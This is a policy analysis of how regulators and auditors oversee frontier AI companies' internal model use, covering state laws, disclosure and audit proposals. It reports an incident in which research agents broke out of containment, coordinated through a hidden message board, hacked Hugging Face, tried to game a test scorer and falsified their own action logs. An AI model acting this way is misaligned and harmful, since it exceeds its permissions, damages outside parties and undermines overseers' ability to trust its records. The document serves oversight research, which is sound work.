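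| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

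The EU has by far the largest fines but the least certain coverage of internal use. California requires public reports, while the EU's disclosures go to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This difference mostly disappears for internal use, because California keeps the summaries covering it confidential.

### What disclosure has produced so far

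By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for about eleven months, and a developer on the standard schedule would have had to file about three summaries of its internal-use assessments. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer filed them or how good they were. California's first annual report is due by 1 January 2027, but it only has to cover safety incidents, in anonymised, combined form.

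Public documents contain some information about internal use, and Charnock and colleagues collect several examples. Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity, and that they used the model widely in the later stages of its development. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and disclosed that researchers used its Codex model to debug the training run for a Codex release. These disclosures are useful, but each company decided what to reveal and how to measure it. The productivity gain that staff experience may differ a lot from the gain in finished research.

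Independent scores can't yet show whether the laws have made developers more transparent. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 out of 100, came out before SB 53 took effect, but it can serve as a baseline for later editions.

The incident rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law, are meant to warn officials of growing danger. In the rules' first year, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions during internal testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident didn't meet the threshold for a report. To meet it, the incident would have had to cause death, injury or a catastrophe, or involve deception of OpenAI that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

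Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, view the law more favorably. They see it as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies choose their own safety practices and governments check the companies' claims. But they conclude that California must strengthen independent assessment, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

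According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Newsom ordered agencies in September 2026 to recommend ways to expand incident reporting and require independent verification. On 7 December, legislators introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomes because it brings SB 53 closer to what he thinks it should have been. However, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it in Congress at the time.

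### Finding out which models to ask about

The most basic problem, according to Kwon and Casper, is that a regulator needs to know a powerful internal model exists before it can ask about it, but often only the developer can tell the regulator. Their example is a federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and even model weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the company. A developer could break the law with a private model for years, and officials might find out only from an employee.

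One solution is to base duties on what a system does, for example whether staff depend on it for important work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but it would still rely on the company's description of itself. Kwon and Casper also suggest that certain duties begin once the total computing a company uses to run a model internally passes a set limit, which would be easier to check.

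It could also give "extensive" use a number. Suppose a law set the limit at 10²³ FLOP. A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token, so it would reach the limit after

10²³ ÷ (8 × 10¹¹) = 1.25 × 10¹¹ tokens

If 500 engineers each had the model generate 10 million tokens a day, they would reach the limit in 25 days. Fifty engineers would take 250 days. The limit is arbitrary, and an agent with permission to change the training code could do serious damage within an hour. Still, an inspector could compare a numerical limit with chip records, which is impossible with a word like "extensively".

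### What developers should disclose

Officials need to know what to ask as well as which models to ask about. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't specify what a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer. Their list covers any model that does what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use the same model. Other definitions of internal use cover only models that outsiders can't use. The broader definition makes sense because a public model may have far more access and far less supervision inside the company.

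| Subject | Examples of what the developer would disclose | Main objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Differences from public models; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing for running models that goes to those doing privileged tasks | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish only rough or relative figures |
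| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may attract bad publicity | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, get around the controls | Redact the public version and use secure channels for the rest |
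| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | May embarrass companies, or discourage them from looking for problems | Keep outside reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think would be very useful and add little burden: the behaviour a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review.

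The share of reviewed changes looks like the most informative of the four items, since the other three call mostly for descriptions, which a company can fill with reassuring generalities. If the share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, officials would have good evidence that people were supervising less of the research. They would then need to find out whether another AI system had taken over the reviews and how many mistakes it missed.

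The public would get a general version of each report with sensitive details removed, while regulators or independent evaluators would get a fuller one in private. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Under a purely quarterly schedule, a company could start using a new model widely the day after filing and not report it for nearly three months. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card, because a card appears only when a company releases a model and may leave out research unrelated to that release.

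They concede that "significant change" needs a better definition. Delaney and others at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested one in April 2026. Under it, a developer would update its report whenever something undermined its published safety case, and would give more detail for bigger increases in risk. If little had changed, the quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one.

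### Secrecy and its costs

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If one company reported moving half its chips to automated research, its rivals could rush to do the same. A detailed description of the monitoring system would help an intruder. Charnock and colleagues also cite METR's concern that companies may stop looking for problems if they have to publish everything they find.

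Reporting also takes time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that hides the real risks. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the burden of their proposal. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, and less afterwards because developers already produce much of the material.

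Reporting only to government answers the objection about rivals fairly well, provided the government can keep the reports confidential. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information about the companies they oversee. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to the summaries. It also lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from public documents if they keep the original for five years and explain, as far as they safely can, the kind of information removed.

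But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers, journalists and rivals from spotting mistakes. Government staff have to spot them instead, using a summary that needn't include the underlying test data. California gave this job to an emergency agency that is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Charnock and colleagues' proposal to publish a general account alongside the private one is better than California's arrangement because it would keep some public scrutiny.

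In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credits SB 53 with holding developers to their own commitments but argues more broadly that transparency alone is insufficient. A company can truthfully disclose weak safeguards and continue its work, as long as the safeguards match its framework.

A company might also claim to have strong safeguards that it lacks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because published frameworks create a written record. That seems too optimistic. The record hurts a company only if contrary evidence comes out, and SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

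Chip records could help check a few of the proposed disclosures, such as the share of computing that goes to running internal models. Someone would have to read the company's code history and talk to its engineers to check how many changes to the training process human experts reviewed. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outsider to do that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois does require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

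## Early 2026: outside auditors check company practices

At the end of 2025, hardly any outsiders had access to an AI company's internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. These evaluators tested what the model could do, usually under a confidential contract, and rarely looked at how the company made decisions.

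Brundage's group wants auditors to examine whole companies, mainly because it thinks tests of a single model miss too much. Several of its members work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win contracts for such audits, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the group's main argument doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

### What an auditor would examine

A good test result can be misleading in several ways. The testers may have missed a riskier internal model. The company may give the tested model a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software divides it into small steps. A company can also protect its public product well but leave the computers that store the model weights exposed.

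Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and governance, which here means how people in the company make and record safety decisions. The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

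Hardware matters because gaps in a company's compute accounts may be a sign of poor record-keeping or a hidden training run. Governance matters partly because it helps an auditor decide which documents to believe. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on an early release.

Auditors would judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

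### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to help readers distinguish an auditor's finding of no serious problems after three weeks from the same finding after three years.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; models the company didn't mention |
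| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the inner workings of important systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; staff in several departments | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
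| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. With heavy investment in the technology, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Level 4 relies on the same kind of evidence from chips that Shavit and others designed for international agreements.

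The cost estimates are guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, but the amounts are small for the largest companies. A $5 million audit would have cost about a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Secrecy and the demands on senior staff's time are probably bigger obstacles to auditing.

### Who pays, and who else can see the secrets

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for most outside assessments today. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditors usually treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

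Some protections are easy to adopt. Payment shouldn't depend on the audit's result, lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and people who leave an AI company to join an auditor should wait before auditing their old employer. An oversight body could also inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can discipline auditors of American public companies.

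None of this stops auditors from hoping to be invited back. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead, and at level 3 the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company. Brundage's group doesn't choose between these options because there is little evidence on which works best, though it wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. As long as audits are voluntary, a company can still reward a friendly evaluator with more access and stop inviting a critical one, even if neither takes money from AI companies.

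Auditors can be a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a review of cloud security and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviewers of AI companies might see where a model's weights are stored and how staff protect them. The usual precautions are to vet reviewers, record which files they open, and make them read the most sensitive files on company premises.

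### Compliance reviews and internal audit departments

Homewood and colleagues propose a compliance review, which is narrower than a full audit and checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

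Companies could choose how serious to make these audits. In the minimal version, an accounting firm looks at public policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists examine internal records, interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

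An internal audit department is a third possibility. Gomez and colleagues describe a team that reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Because the team belongs to the company, it can see secret material with less risk of a leak, and it can return to a problem as often as necessary. They suggest the head of audit could bring in outside specialists for particular jobs.

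They also compare how quickly different findings go out of date. Findings about a model become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways to defeat its safeguards. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about who can approve or stop a project last longest. A sensible audit plan would therefore check models often and the company's decision-making less often.

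Brundage and colleagues don't think internal auditors are independent enough to reassure outsiders by themselves. That seems right, since the public would still be relying on the company's account of its own work. But internal auditors could make an outside audit much cheaper by finding missing records and fixing simple mistakes beforehand.

It is less clear which kind of auditor employees would speak more openly to. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares that would lose value. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help, but they can't guarantee that staff will talk.

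### Did the company test the model before staff used it?

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for dangerous abilities before more than 100 employees use it. The company says it finished testing one model on 3 March and opened access on 5 March. An auditor would need roughly the following evidence to confirm this.

| What the auditor must establish | Documents | Interviews | System records |
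|---|---|---|---|
| What the company promised | The framework in force in March; internal guidance on which tests count | The person who interprets the rule | Edit history of both documents |
| Which models staff used | The company's list of internal models | Engineers, without their managers present | Logs of requests to internal models; compute records |
| Whether the testers had the same model as the staff | The test report | The testers | Fingerprints of the weights in the tests and in daily use |
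| Whether the tests finished first | The dated approval | The manager who approved wider use | Time stamps of the tests; changes to access permissions |
| Whether the tests could have found a problem | The test plan; early drafts of the report | The testers, about anything they had no time to do | Raw results; the auditor's own repeat of some tests |

The auditor should begin with the request logs, because they can include models that staff used but nobody tested. Test reports cover only the models that were tested, so every model in them will seem to have followed the rule.

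Checking every model may take too long. Suppose staff used 40 models and versions in a year, and four of them skipped the tests. An auditor who picks 10 at random misses all four with probability

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

and so has about a 70% chance of catching at least one. Checking 20 raises the chance to about 95%. As with chips, this holds only if the list is complete, though compute records might reveal a separate system whose logs the company had left out.

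This would be a level 2 audit because it depends on log samples and interviews in several departments. A level 1 auditor would probably see the test report and the approval, and accept the two dates without checking them.

If 20 employees each run 50 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), 1,000 copies of the model are at work while the company is still under its limit of 100 employees. A compliance review would find that the company has kept its promise, but an adequacy review should find that the promise limits the number of employees when it should limit the number of copies.

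### What METR tried

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, with more inside access than evaluators normally get. According to Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, this was the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer, and METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

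Those findings are good evidence that an outsider can be useful even at a company with a strong safety team. But the pilot was small, with one evaluator making a short visit and covering only some of the monitoring systems. It also tested whether a safeguard worked, not whether Anthropic had followed its framework over the past year.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was much broader. It covered February and March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used those models. METR combined this with its own tests and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

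METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

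When agents struggled with a hard task, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish it or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial test scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

These conclusions cover only what was plausible in two months of 2026, and METR expected the situation to change quickly. They also rest partly on the companies' own statements. For example, METR judged that people could often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, partly because companies said they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements were false, monitoring at that company might be weaker than METR thought. On Brundage's scale, an assessment that accepts such statements can't rank above level 2.

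Still, METR drew conclusions about the companies that tests of a single released model would not have supported. It argues that assessing a company periodically is a more promising way to study misaligned AI than assessing each new model at release.

METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that assessed the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research. METR (2026) published its review, then an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. It promised another review if the published changes affected its opinion. This is a modest form of auditing, but it let someone outside Anthropic test the reasoning and say publicly how the text should change.

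### Illinois makes audits compulsory

All of this work was voluntary. Illinois became the first US state to require regular audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's legislature originally included a similar clause in the RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it disappeared during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

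The law, formally titled the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. It requires them to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor has to check whether the company followed that framework. The section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

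The auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material violations and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

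The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor begins a year later. As of December 2026, nobody has carried out an audit under it. The draft federal bill that would override state laws could still interfere with the audit requirement. The audit clause also sets a deadline for publishing a report once it is finished, but no deadline for finishing it.

Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A level 2 audit might cost as much as the largest fine for a first violation. A developer that skips safety work may have more to fear from the published report than from the fine, especially if customers or insurers read the report.

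### Who is qualified?

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This would rule out level 3 for any audit that the developer paid for.

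Few organisations have all the skills needed for these audits. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and found that the strengths of the large accounting firms and the AI evaluators hardly overlap. KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the technology, but as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. An accounting firm that subcontracted to an evaluator would cover most of the gaps, and the Illinois wording on contracting with experts seems to allow this.

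Finding enough experts is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations assessing frontier AI employ only a few hundred people on this work. At the time of their estimate, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. If several large developers need auditors in early 2028, some may get auditors who can check the paperwork but can't tell whether a test was any good.

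### What is there to audit against?

A common objection to all these proposals is that nobody has agreed what a safe AI company should do. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria specific enough for such a check. They also concede that existing laws mostly require companies to have a policy without saying much about its content. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide such criteria either.

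Auditors can start with the developer's own framework, as they will in Illinois. This works well when the framework is specific. An auditor can check, for example, whether a company kept a promise to test a model before more than 100 employees use it. Homewood and colleagues quote a weaker commitment from Anthropic's framework, that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company can't break that commitment, because "may" doesn't require it to do anything. Laws that punish broken promises, as SB 53 does, encourage this kind of wording.

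Auditors can have the opposite effect if they report which promises were too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues recommend requiring such reports and suggest replacing optional language with conditions that trigger a definite action. For example, an auditor might report that nobody could say what "extensive" internal use meant. The company could then set a limit of 100 employees, and the next auditor might point out that the limit doesn't count AI agents. An auditor who works for several companies could also carry a good rule from one to another.

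Brundage likewise wants standards to change in response to daily practice, but he would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating a specific set of standards. Specific standards carry a risk too, because companies may focus on what auditors measure and neglect the rest.

METR's Frontier Risk Report suggests that some useful audits don't need a standard. METR gathered evidence about whether something dangerous could happen inside the companies, without first deciding which rules they should have followed. The Illinois law doesn't require auditors to investigate this kind of risk. They must recommend better ways for a company to comply with the law and its own framework, but they don't have to say whether the framework is good enough.

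## Mid-2026: incidents and insiders reveal unreleased research

By mid-2026 outside evaluators had examined only small parts of a few AI companies, and the audits Illinois will require were still more than a year away. Much of what the public learned about unreleased models that summer and autumn came from an accident and from employees.

In a July accident, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the public would not have learned what it could do from using a product. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

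### Who knew, and when

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | During training, agents reach the internet without permission, helped by messages they leave for each other on an internal service | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity from a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
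| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the internal service, and they shut it down | OpenAI's responders; the service's maker hears of the security flaw on 6 July |
| 8 July | A day after the evaluations resume, agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
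| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to evidence of the attack, and they tell Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then, Hugging Face's own investigation had found OpenAI's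 server name, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

OpenAI's monitoring systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both. They let the first evaluation continue and treated the second problem mainly as a security vulnerability to patch. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the messages between agents, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An auditor who checked only whether the alerts worked might have found no problem.

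### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

A California state official confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the hack fell short of SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It is less clear whether Europe's incident rules applied, because the model mainly responsible was never on the market.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

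A broader definition of an incident might not have produced a report early enough. Suppose SB 53 had covered any serious loss of control over AI agents, whether or not it hurt anyone. If OpenAI had counted the law's 15 days from 5 July, when its responders found agents in control of an internal service, its report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If it had counted from the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Only a report on the events of 26 May, due on 10 June, would have given the state much time to ask questions.

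### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They worked there for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
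- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to hide what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the hacking test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI suggested the last question and also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement ruled out questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did but not why OpenAI took so long to notice, and the account of the missed alerts still comes only from OpenAI.

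Within those limits, the investigators had good access. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant all of them to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer into passing them. News reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned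 tasks.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small, experimental and easy to spot. METR found no sign of larger falsifications but couldn't rule them out. The finding matters beyond this incident because almost every plan for auditing AI research relies on logs.

The investigators checked how complete their records were. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95%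 of the activity on the board. Auditors could use the same test whenever a company selects the records they see.

The investigators couldn't run the research model to see how it would behave in other situations, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves and had to request each dataset.

They also couldn't read most of what they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, reading one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) would take 50 hours, and reading all 1,300 transcripts would take more than 30 working years even at that length. So the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two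 datasets. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR didn't catch any of them lying but isn't confident that it would have.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it trained the research model. METR says the redactions took out nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its findings.

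### Would a test of the finished model have caught this?

In May, two months before the attack, Apollo Research (2026) warned that tests before release are less useful if a model can detect that it is being tested. A deceptive model could behave well during testing and differently once people start using it.

Apollo Research also wants independent evaluators to review how developers train their models. Developers would show the evaluators sensitive internal material, and the evaluators would publish only their conclusions. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider. But it argues that finding out how a model comes to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals, takes different skills, which evaluators could build by working with several companies. This would work only if such reviews became normal across the industry. Apollo would presumably carry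 out some of the reviews, so it has a stake in the proposal.

The Hugging Face incident supports the case for examining models before the release stage, for simpler reasons than a model recognising a test. A pre-release test would not have included the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with filters against hacking, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The behaviour also depended on hundreds of agents sharing one internal service, so testers working with a single copy of either model would probably have missed it.

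The training records from May contained warning signs, and a reviewer who read them at the time could have found the message board more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the research agents trained while the board and the unauthorised internet access were available, so they may have picked up the habit during training. METR couldn't investigate this because training was outside its scope.

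The incident also exposes a gap in the rule that a developer must test a new model before its staff use it widely. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test the rule requires. A rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities should also specify how securely the developer must run them.

### Legal protection for insiders

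Some OpenAI employees had noticed the agents' behaviour in May. Any of them could in principle have told someone outside the company, but doing so might not have been safe. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half the group signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

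California's SB 53 includes part of what they asked for. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to address it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

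These protections have large gaps. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not qualify. The protections don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who saw the agents' messages in May would also have struggled to show that they pointed to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

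*SB 53* also requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. However, CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain the contents of reports filed by companies or their employees through a public records request. The state instead shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public may therefore never hear about a problem even if an employee follows the rules for reporting it.

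### A shelved model and three dismissals

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on an upcoming Astra model until stronger security controls were in place, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

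The September report is decent evidence that an internal test can stop a release. It doesn't show whether the standard was strict enough, or what OpenAI's staff did with the model afterwards.

Three days later the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

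OpenAI and the three researchers it fired give very different accounts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused all three of a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI didn't disclose the specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR. In a later statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

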